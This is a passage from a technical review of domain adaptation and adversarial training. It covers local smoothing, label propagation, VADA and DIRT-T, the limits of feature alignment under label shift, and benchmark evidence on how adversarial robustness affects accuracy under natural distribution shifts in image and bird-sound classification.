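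Recent theory of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar features, also treats domain shift separately. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) bounds the error on a new domain by the contrastive loss plus a correction for how far each class's average features have moved. A low contrastive loss does not by itself make that correction small.

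### Shifts of 3 and 1

Suppose the source data contain equal numbers of tortoises and sea turtles. The tortoises are spread evenly within 0.2 of −1, and the sea turtles within 0.2 of +1. The perturbation radius is also 0.2. The classifier labels points to the left of 0 "tortoise" and points to the right "sea turtle".

After a shift of 3, the tortoises lie around 2 and the sea turtles around 4. Every source point is at least 0.8 from the boundary and every target point is at least 1.8 from it, so the local penalty is zero on both domains. The classifier still labels every target animal a sea turtle and is wrong on half of them.

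For classifiers with a single threshold, the terms of the bound are $R_S=0$, $D=1$ and $e^*=0.5$. $D$ is at its maximum because a threshold to the left of all the data and one at 1.5 disagree on every source point and on no target point. $e^*$ is 0.5 because any threshold that separates one domain correctly is wrong on half of the other. The bound is therefore 1.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A more flexible classifier could switch class three times along the line and get everything right, but neither the source labels nor the local penalty favours such a classifier.

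After a shift of 1, the target tortoises lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the boundary cuts their cluster in half, so a quarter of all target points are misclassified. The penalty on the source points is still zero, so it does not move the boundary. Smoothing around the target points as well does move it, because the boundary must then stay at least 0.2 away from every point in both domains. It can lie between −0.6 and −0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.6 and still separate the source classes.

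| Boundary | Source error | Penalty on both domains | Target error | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The training objective cannot distinguish these two classifiers, and neither can the bound, which one of them attains exactly.

Under other shifts, however, correct source labels can spread to nearby target points, because a zero penalty with a radius of 0.2 forces the same prediction on points up to 0.4 apart.

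| Shift to the right | Source cluster within 0.4 of the target tortoises | Label that a zero penalty forces on them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | Tortoises | Tortoise |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | None | Either is possible |
| 1.2 to 2.8 | Sea turtles | Sea turtle |
| Above 2.8 | None | Either is possible for a flexible classifier |

For shifts from 1.2 to 2.8, smoothing both domains does more harm than the three premises suggest, because it links the two domains but with the wrong labels.

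For shifts between 0.8 and 1.2, the result depends on where the boundary starts. Smoothing tends to move the boundary out of the target cluster through the nearer edge, because fewest target points lie close to the boundary when it is outside the cluster. If the boundary starts at 0, a shift of 0.9 puts 25% of the target tortoises on the wrong side, and smoothing corrects them. A shift of 1.1 puts 75% on the wrong side, and smoothing moves the rest there too.

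### When unlabelled target data are enough

A defender of local smoothing can reply by invoking the cluster assumption, that the data form separate clusters and points in the same cluster belong to the same class. A good decision boundary then avoids dense regions, and unlabelled target data show where these are. But neither the boundary at −0.5 nor the one at +0.5 cuts through a cluster, so something more is needed to match each target cluster to its correct label.

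Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, give conditions under which smoothing makes this connection. They divide each class into subpopulations, each with a source part and a target part. They assume that any set of points making up at most half of a subpopulation, with the two parts weighted equally, grows by at least a factor $c>1$ when extended to include every point of that subpopulation whose neighbourhood overlaps that of a point in the set. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) introduced this expansion assumption, but its guarantee for domain adaptation requires the initial predictions on the target to be mostly correct.

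At a shift of 0.6, the target tortoises make up half of their subpopulation and their neighbourhoods reach half of the source tortoises. The set grows from 50% to 75%, so $c=1.5$. At a shift of 1 or 3 it does not grow, so the assumption fails.

Under the expansion assumption, Cai and colleagues prove that the target error is at most

$$\max\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\,\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an upper limit on the share of points whose neighbourhood crosses a true class boundary, and $r$ is the largest factor by which a subpopulation becomes more common in the target. The margin $\gamma$ is how much more often an initial source classifier gives the right class than any wrong one within each subpopulation. With $c=1.5$, $r=1$, $\mu=0.001$ and an initial classifier that is right on 95% of source points in each subpopulation, so that $\gamma=0.9$, the final classifier's target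 error is at most 4.4%, even if the initial classifier is wrong on every target point.

This is an exception to the third premise, because a chain of nearby data connects the domains without an alignment term. The proof assumes, without analysing how, that training finds the low-penalty classifier closest to the initial one on the source. Cai and colleagues also tested FixMatch, a method that keeps predictions consistent across altered versions of an image, on a task where the mix of subpopulations within each class changes. It outperformed distribution-matching methods by more than 8 percentage points. These alterations can move an image much farther in pixel space than a small adversarial ball allows, so the result supports consistency in general more than adversarial smoothing.

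### VADA and DIRT-T

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built two methods on the cluster assumption. The first, VADA, minimises

$$L_S+\lambda_d A+\lambda_s\Omega_S+\lambda_t(\Omega_T+H_T),$$

where $L_S$ is the loss on labelled source images, $A$ is an alignment term based on a domain classifier, and $\Omega_S$ and $\Omega_T$ are virtual adversarial penalties on the two domains. $H_T$ is the average entropy of the predictions on target images.

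The entropy term and the smoothing term are both necessary. A model that gives every class equal probability on every target image incurs no smoothing penalty, but its entropy is as high as possible. With the entropy term alone, a model could be confident at every data point and still change its prediction right next to it.

Shu and colleagues argue that penalising target points also tightens the target-error bound by ruling out some classifiers. For the clusters at a shift of 0.7, many thresholds that separate the source classes disagree about the target tortoises, and the bound is 0.5. Only thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6 also have zero penalty on both domains. They agree on every point, so the bound for this smaller set of classifiers falls to 0. At a shift of 1, however, the thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5 both remain, and the bound stays at 0.5.

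The second method, DIRT-T, starts from a trained VADA model and drops the source loss and the alignment term. It then reduces the penalty and the entropy on the target alone, since the best classifier for both domains together may not be the best for the target. It keeps each change small by penalising the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions.

Shu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured target accuracy. They first normalised each image by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. MNIST-M puts the MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and STL contains photographs of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10.

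| Source and target | Source only | Alignment only | VADA without smoothing | VADA | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 59.9% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 82.4% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 40.9% | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 88.6% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 86.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
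| CIFAR-10 to STL | 77.0% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% | Not reported |
| STL to CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

Smoothing improved VADA on six of the seven tasks, by 0.8 to 11.4 points. But VADA also used alignment on the digit and traffic-sign tasks, so the gains there show what smoothing adds to alignment, not what it achieves alone.

The tasks on which Shu and colleagues set the alignment weight to zero provide a better test. Without alignment, VADA raised accuracy from 62.6% to 71.4% when adapting from STL to CIFAR-10, and from 77.0% to 78.3% in the other direction. In a task that recognises people's activities from Wi-Fi signals, with one room as the source and another as the target, it raised accuracy from 35.7% to 53.0%, while alignment alone reached 38.0%. Local terms on unlabelled target data can therefore produce a substantial gain without alignment. But Shu and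 colleagues chose the weights using 1,000 labelled target examples, which a learner in strict domain adaptation would not have.

When Shu and colleagues adapted from MNIST to SVHN without normalising the images, which left a larger shift, the entropy term quickly led to a degenerate solution, so they removed it from VADA for that case. VADA then reached 47.5% accuracy and DIRT-T 54.5%, compared with 73.3% and 76.5% with normalised images. Normalisation removes some differences in brightness and contrast before training starts, so the results fit the view that smoothing works when the remaining shift is moderate.

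A related approach, self-training, has a model label the target data and learn from its own confident labels. *MAST* (2026), which applies self-training to detecting animal sounds, interprets it as approximate DRO. It shows that the training distribution approaches the target distribution as the labels become more accurate and cover more of the data. This result depends on the labels improving. In the clusters shifted by 3, a source model could confidently label every target point and be wrong on half, and training on those labels would only reinforce its mistakes.

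### Aligned features with the wrong labels

Global alignment has a counterexample as simple as the shifted clusters. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) spread the source evenly from −1 to 0 and the target evenly from 1 to 2. Source points are positive above −0.5, and target points are positive below 1.5. A classifier that labels only the points between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is right on both domains.

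Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source point and subtract 1 from every target point. The features of both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every measure of the difference between their distributions is zero. But the positive source points lie in the upper half of that range and the positive target points in the lower half. Any classifier on these features is therefore right on one domain exactly where it is wrong on the other. Alignment has reduced $D$ to 0 and raised $e^*$ from 0 to 1.

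*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) traces this trade-off to how the two terms are defined. The divergence is a maximum over classifiers, while the joint error is a minimum. Features that discard information leave classifiers with fewer ways to tell the domains apart, but also fewer ways to classify both domains correctly.

Shu and colleagues similarly argue that if the domains do not overlap, a very flexible feature extractor can transform the target points in any way. For the clusters shifted by 3, it could give the target tortoises the features of source sea turtles and the target sea turtles those of source tortoises. Alignment would be perfect and source error zero, yet every target answer would be wrong.

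They also varied the layer at which a network adapted from MNIST to SVHN had to align its features.

| Position of the aligned layer | Measured divergence | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers before the last | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| Six layers before the last | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |

The better-aligned features gave much worse target accuracy. The divergence figures are lower bounds from a simple classifier, so the true divergence may be larger. When Shu and colleagues repeated the test with VADA, target accuracy rose to 61.5% and 70.4%. Local smoothing can therefore help rule out bad alignments, because it penalises an extractor that scatters neighbouring images among different classes, but it cannot rule out an alignment that swaps two whole clusters lying far apart.

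### When the class proportions change

Alignment can even do harm when the source classifier would have worked without it. Suppose sea turtles make up 50% of the source and 10% of the target, but each species looks the same in both. Then a classifier that is perfect on the source is also perfect on the target.

If the feature distributions are identical, the classifier must answer "sea turtle" equally often in both domains. Call this share $p$. Its error rate in each domain is at least the difference between $p$ and the true share of sea turtles, so

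$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ |0.5-p|+|0.1-p|\ \ge\ 0.4.$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for classifiers that must give positive answers at equal rates to two groups of people. The same proof works for domains. Zhao and colleagues state a bound for domain adaptation using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. That bound is much weaker in this example, at about 0.07.

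A classifier that is perfect on the source can still reach the bound of 0.4 if the extractor gives 40% of the target images, all of them tortoises, the features of sea turtles. The transport term in GLOT-DR rewards the same mistake. Tortoises make up 90% of the target but only 50% of the source, so any coupling must pair tortoises making up at least 40% of the target mass with source sea turtles.

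Partial alignment weakens the bound but does not remove it. If the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is $t$, the shares of "sea turtle" answers in the two domains differ by at most $t$, so the two errors sum to at least $0.4-t$. A small alignment weight may therefore add little error, but only because it leaves the feature distributions different.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training domain-adversarial networks on three digit datasets with different class proportions. In four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy continued to improve. The pattern fits the theory, and they saw it again on artificially unbalanced data. It does not prove that the different proportions caused the decline, because ordinary overtraining could produce a similar one.

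Smoothing on unlabelled target data avoids this conflict because it never compares how common the classes are. In Cai and colleagues' bound, increasing the share of tortoises from 50% to 90% only sets $r$ to 1.8, which raises the earlier limit from 4.4% to 8%. This advantage still requires each target cluster to lie close enough to source points of its own class.

### Aligning within classes

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls ordinary alignment "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ, and proposes matching the features within each class instead. One cannot simply add this to overall alignment. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the feature distributions of sea turtles and tortoises, each the same in both domains. Matching the domains overall then requires

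$$0.5\,q_1+0.5\,q_0=0.1\,q_1+0.9\,q_0,$$

and hence $q_1=q_0$, so the features say nothing about the species. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves this impossibility for features that must satisfy two fairness criteria at once, with groups of people in place of domains.

Reweighting the source avoids the contradiction. Weights of 0.2 for sea turtles and 1.8 for tortoises give the source the target's proportions, so features that match within each class also match overall. But the learner must estimate the target proportions without target labels, and a wrong estimate brings back part of the contradiction.

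*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the appearance of the classes to change as well as their proportions. It assumes that the ratio of target to source density within a class is the same function of the input for every class:

$$\frac{q_T(x\mid y)}{q_S(x\mid y)}=h(x)\quad\text{for every class }y.$$

For example, beach pictures might become three times as common among both sea turtles and tortoises. The factor $h(x)$ cancels when comparing the two classes at a given input, so only the change in class proportions affects the prediction. If the source model gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "sea turtle", the odds are 9 to 1. The prior odds are even in the source but 1 to 9 in the target, so the corrected odds are even and the probability is 0.5.

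This correction needs no alignment term, but it requires source data wherever there are target data. After a shift of 3, the source density around 2 and 4 is zero, so the ratio is undefined there, and correcting for class proportions cannot supply the missing labels.

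## When adversarial training helps or harms under natural shift

As argued above, domain shifts often move data outside the balls that local smoothing covers. Adversarial training still affects predictions far from the training points, because it changes which features the model uses. If it moves weight from a turtle's shell to the background, the model can do worse on unusual backgrounds than a normally trained model would. Local smoothing can therefore make a shift more harmful, rather than just failing to help.

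The evidence differs between three kinds of change. Synthetic corruption applies noise, blur or a similar filter to an image, damaging both object and background. A style change replaces photographs with paintings, cartoons or sketches. A correlation shift breaks a correlation from the training data, as when sea turtles start to appear on beaches.

### Why an attacker's budget favours spurious features

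*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses the closed form of the adversarial loss in linear regression to study broken correlations. The label is $Y=\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\cdot X+W$, where the input $X$ and the noise $W$ are Gaussian. Only the core features, which determine the label, have non-zero weights in $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. The spurious features may correlate with them but add no information about the label once the core features are known.

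A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\theta\cdot X$. An attacker who can change the input by $r$ with $\|r\|\le\epsilon$ can shift this prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and will shift it in the direction that increases the error. Hence

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\theta\cdot(X+r)\big)^2=\big(|Y-\theta\cdot X|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

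The error without an attack is Gaussian with mean zero. If $\sigma_\theta$ is its standard deviation, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta\approx0.80\,\sigma_\theta$. Expanding the square and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_*+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is lowest at $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. The other two terms penalise weights with a large dual norm, so the total loss is generally lowest at different weights, which may use spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, so training does not get stuck in a poor local minimum.

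Suppose there is no noise and two features, the first core and the second spurious, both equal the label in training. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict every training label exactly, so they have the same ordinary training loss. The largest error an attacker can cause depends on the norm that limits the attack.

| Limit on the attack | Largest error with weights (1, 0) | Largest error with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
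|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$, the maximum norm) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

When the weights are equal, a Euclidean attacker does best by moving each feature by $0.71\,\epsilon$, which shifts the prediction by $2\times0.5\times0.71\,\epsilon = 0.71\,\epsilon$. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can move both features by the full $\epsilon$, so spreading the weight gives no protection.

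If the second feature flips its sign in a new domain, the model with weights (1, 0) is still exactly right, but the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) predicts $0.5Y-0.5Y=0$ whatever the label is. Euclidean adversarial training selects the model with equal weights, because an equal split has the smallest Euclidean norm among weights with a given sum. More spurious features make the problem worse. With one core feature and 99 spurious ones, all equal to the label, equal weights of 0.01 reduce the attacker's effect to $0.1\,\epsilon$. If the 99 spurious features then flip, the prediction becomes $-0.98Y$.

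Real spurious features are rarely perfect copies of the label. Suppose the label has a standard deviation of 1 and the second feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary regression would ignore the second feature, since it only adds noise. But with an attack budget of 0.2, the adversarial loss is 0.040 for weights (1, 0) and about 0.034 for equal weights. With a budget of 0.05, the losses are 0.0025 and 0.0066, so using the core feature alone is better. Putting some weight on the second feature lowers the adversarial loss once the budget exceeds about 0.08. Adversarial training therefore favours a spurious feature only when its correlation with the label is fairly reliable relative to the budget.

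Under the maximum norm, the effect of adversarial training depends on the scale of the features. If the second, spurious feature is three times the label, a weight of 1/3 on it alone predicts perfectly, and a maximum-norm attack shifts the prediction by only $\epsilon/3$. Training against such attacks moves all the weight to this feature, so if its sign flips, every prediction changes from $Y$ to $-Y$.

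Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. As the budget grew, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training put a larger share of the squared weights on spurious features. Maximum-norm training did so only after they scaled those features up. They then changed the correlations at random, which hurt models with access to all five features more than models restricted to the core ones.

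The theory covers the expected loss, not a finite sample, and assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Backgrounds fit this assumption fairly well, but colour fits it less well because the same pixels carry both an object's colour and its shape.

### Twenty ImageNet models

Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 networks. Half were trained against Euclidean attacks with radii from 0.25 to 5, and half against maximum-norm attacks with radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. One of the test sets, ObjectNet, contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur and other corruptions to ordinary ImageNet pictures, so each object keeps its usual background.

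Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, from 75.8% to 56.1% for ResNet-50 at the largest Euclidean radius. To account for this drop, Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on each shifted test set by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for all models on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

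Their tests with swapped backgrounds are more direct. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, from a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model depends on the background matching the class. It was larger than under ordinary training in nine of the ten Euclidean models, but in only five of the ten maximum-norm models. For a ResNet-50 trained at a Euclidean radius of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

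Waterbirds, a second test, places pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Bird and background match in 95% of training pictures and half of test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new last layer for this task, to preserve the robustness of the earlier layers. All ten Euclidean models and six of the ten maximum-norm models lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

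The two norms also differed when Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its background. On a task with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On the full task with 1,000 classes, only Euclidean training did so consistently. They suggest that background differences have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, which would fit the scale condition for the maximum norm. However, they did not measure this scale, and their theory does not explain why some maximum-norm models relied less on backgrounds than ordinary models did.

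Spurious features can also raise robust accuracy without adversarial training. The team tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most images in half of the classes were redder and most in the other half were greener. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked them on test images with the same pattern of tints. Strengthening the link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy on unattacked images. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual attack radius of 8/255, so a small attack could not easily erase it. High robust accuracy on one distribution may therefore come partly from a feature that no longer predicts the class after a shift.

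### When the core feature has the stronger signal

The mixed results for the maximum norm have a possible explanation in Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, who identify conditions in which such perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features. They replace adversarial training, which changes model and perturbations together, with two stages:

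1. Train a linear classifier on clean data and use its gradient to perturb every training point once.
2. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed data and test it on clean data in which the spurious correlation is absent.

Each example has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $+\mu_1$ when the label is $+1$ and $-\mu_1$ when it is $-1$. The spurious feature is Gaussian with mean $+\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$, and the sign of this mean matches the label in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. A feature is easier to separate when its two clusters lie further apart relative to their spread.

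A rough calculation of the effect uses each feature's signal, which is the average of the feature times the label. The core signal is $\mu_1$ and the spurious signal is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. A maximum-norm perturbation moves both features against the label by $\epsilon$, which subtracts $\epsilon$ from both signals, so the weaker signal loses a larger share of its value. A linear discriminant, a standard classifier that here weights each feature by its signal divided by its variance within a class, will then rely less on the weaker feature. The table uses $\epsilon=0.1$.

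| Share of matches, $\zeta$ | $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ | Core signal | Spurious signal | Relative weight of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 and 1 | 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.3 | Falls |
| 95% | 1 and 1 | 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.8 | Falls slightly |
| 95% | 2 and 1 | 2.0 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 0.8 | Falls |
| 95% | 1 and 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 | 1.8 to 1.7 | Rises |

The pattern agrees with the more exact analysis by Wang and colleagues, who find that maximum-norm perturbations can improve accuracy under the shift when the bias is moderate, over a broad range of feature separability. When the bias is strong, accuracy can still improve if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, but it can fall if the spurious feature is easier to separate.

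Euclidean perturbations, by contrast, move each feature in proportion to its weight. With the same noise in both features, the spurious one varies more within a class because it sometimes has the wrong sign. The discriminant therefore gives it less weight relative to its signal, and the perturbation removes a smaller share of that signal. In the first row of the table, a Euclidean perturbation of length 0.1 would remove about 10% of the core signal and 5% of the spurious signal. Wang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement from Euclidean perturbations and attributed a few isolated gains to noise.

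They checked the results on synthetic data with one core and one spurious feature per example, each a single number. They found similar patterns when they repeated the test with standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at every step. But the classifiers were still linear, and the theoretical comparison used a perturbation budget of only 0.01 for values of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ from 0.5 to 3. There is also no ready measure of how separable the object and background are in photographs. The work therefore shows that maximum-norm training does not always increase reliance on spurious features, but it does not show how often this holds in deep networks.

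### Style, viewpoint and corruption in 55 models

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader comparison of 55 ImageNet models. The results are historical, but they report different kinds of shift separately. The researchers trained their own adversarial networks on maximum-norm attacks with a radius of 4/255. The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial training for ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B, and ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network from 2022.

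| Kind of change | Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ImageNet | 75.9% to 66.1% | 75.8% to 73.4% | 84.3% to 78.1% |
| Style | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 35.4% to 40.3% | 32.8% to 50.7% | 53.5% to 59.4% |
| Style | Stylized-ImageNet (artificial textures) | 7.4% to 13.2% | 10.9% to 22.2% | 23.9% to 25.2% |
| Style | ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0% to 21.8% | 23.7% to 35.7% | 40.1% to 45.1% |
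| Background and viewpoint | ObjectNet | 17.9% to 9.1% | 13.2% to 12.7% | 27.1% to 17.7% |
| Viewpoint | ImageNet-V | 12.5% to 7.5% | 13.3% to 9.4% | 22.0% to 12.8% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under style changes in eight of nine comparisons but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs for all three networks. Accuracy fell on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V for every network, though only slightly on ObjectNet for ViT-B.

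Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to models relying more on shape and less on texture. They removed fine detail from images and gradually restored it. Adversarially trained models regained their accuracy with less detail than ordinary models, which suggests that they rely more on coarse structure. Relying on shape can help with cartoons, which often keep an object's outline while changing its texture, but it may help less with unusual viewpoints, which change the outline.

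The effect of adversarial training on ImageNet-C error depended on the network. Liu and colleagues measured error relative to AlexNet's, so lower figures are better. Adversarial training raised this relative error from 76.7% to 84.7% for ResNet-50 and from 44.6% to 59.3% for ConvNeXt-L, but lowered it from 65.7% to 63.4% for ViT-B. These results are compatible with the roughly constant ratio that Moayeri and colleagues found on corrupted images. If accuracy on corrupted images falls in proportion to ordinary accuracy, the ratio between them stays the same while the error rises.

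### Controlling for ordinary accuracy

Comparisons like these need to separate the effect of robustness from that of lower ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard baseline. It evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of original and shifted test sets, and on many pairs, accuracy on the shifted set followed accuracy on the original set very closely. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by imitating the original process, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation after a transformation that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%.

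The transformation affects the interpretation of the ObjectNet ratios. Suppose a model with 76% ordinary accuracy scores 19% on a shifted test set. If a second model has 66% ordinary accuracy and lies on the same line, with a slope of 1 after the transformation, it would score about 12%. The ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.18, although both models lie on the same line. A lower ratio is therefore not enough to show that adversarial training made a model more dependent on spurious features.

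The figures from Liu and colleagues support this caution. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ObjectNet ratio from 0.24 to 0.14. But VGG-13, an older network with ordinary training and 69.6% accuracy on ImageNet, has a ratio of 0.15. Matching models by ordinary accuracy gives a fairer comparison:

| Network and training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary | 72.2% | 13.4% | 27.6% |
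| ResNet-152, adversarial | 72.4% | 13.0% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.2% | 20.0% | 40.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |

At equal ordinary accuracy, the adversarially trained networks score only 0.4 and 2.3 points lower on ObjectNet, but about 19 points higher on ImageNet-R. The paired networks also differ in architecture, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training. It suggests that much of the large drop on ObjectNet is associated with lower ordinary accuracy, while the advantage on ImageNet-R's changed styles is not. Tests that swap backgrounds give stronger evidence than ObjectNet for greater reliance on backgrounds.

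Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, examined whether robust accuracy can predict accuracy under shift. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks across nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. For each pair, they fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then checked whether other measures, including error under Euclidean attacks of two sizes, correlated with the residuals.

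On its own, adversarial error correlated with error under natural shift, but it added little or no information beyond ordinary accuracy. It correlated strongly with error on synthetic corruptions, so it can be useful if those are the expected problem. The best predictor of accuracy in a new domain was accuracy on other shifted datasets.

The networks in this survey differed in architecture, data augmentation and fine-tuning, but none of the listed models was adversarially trained. The result therefore concerns robust accuracy as a measurement, not the effect of adversarial training on a given network. Wenzel and colleagues also found that the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy varied greatly between datasets. For some pairs of datasets, models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy had very different accuracy after the shift.

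Miller and colleagues had already reported exceptions of this kind. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the close relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy under shift. Controlling for ordinary accuracy is therefore much more informative for some shifts than for others.

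### Bird recordings from new places

Adversarial training has improved performance under a natural shift outside image recognition. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that targeted individual birds and tested them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones. The test recordings contain background noise and overlapping calls, and come from different devices and places. This natural shift resembles artificial corruption more than a broken correlation.

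Heinrich and colleagues adapted TRADES to recordings with several species. The networks receive a spectrogram, an image of a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and the perturbations were limited to a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 on standardised spectrograms. One version used perturbations that increase the classification loss, and the other used perturbations that change the features. They compared both versions with ordinary training for ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, which classifies a sound by its similarity to learned examples called prototypes.

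The score in the table is average precision, averaged over species. It is higher when a model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Training | Mean of seven test sets | PER | HSN | NBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial, loss | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial, features | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
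| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Adversarial, loss | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Adversarial, features | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Adversarial training improved the average score in all four comparisons, with the largest gains on PER, a particularly noisy set with many overlapping calls. It brought almost no gain on NBP, where ordinary training already scored 0.68, and ConvNeXt with feature-based perturbations lost 0.03 on HSN.

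Heinrich and colleagues also estimated the distance between training and test recordings for each test set. Larger distances tended to go with larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for the feature-based version and 0.43 for the loss-based one. With only seven test sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the pattern could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from smoothing around the inputs, because the adversarial versions perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs, while ordinary training perturbed neither. The team also chose the radius using another set of field recordings, so the choice already accounted for a similar shift.

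The trained models were not robust in the usual sense. Under a ten-step attack on the classification loss with a radius of 0.05, half the training radius, every model lost more than 99% of its performance. Training had used a single-step search, and a stronger attack could easily find more damaging perturbations. The training perturbations may therefore have helped mainly as data augmentation, by exposing the network to more varied spectrograms. If so, the gain under shift did not depend on achieving a low worst-case loss within the training radius.

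### One perturbation for a whole domain

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each example separately, so it cannot detect when a feature behaves differently across domains. Xin and colleagues connect adversarial training with invariant learning, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. They propose domain-wise adversarial training, in which all examples from a domain share one perturbation.

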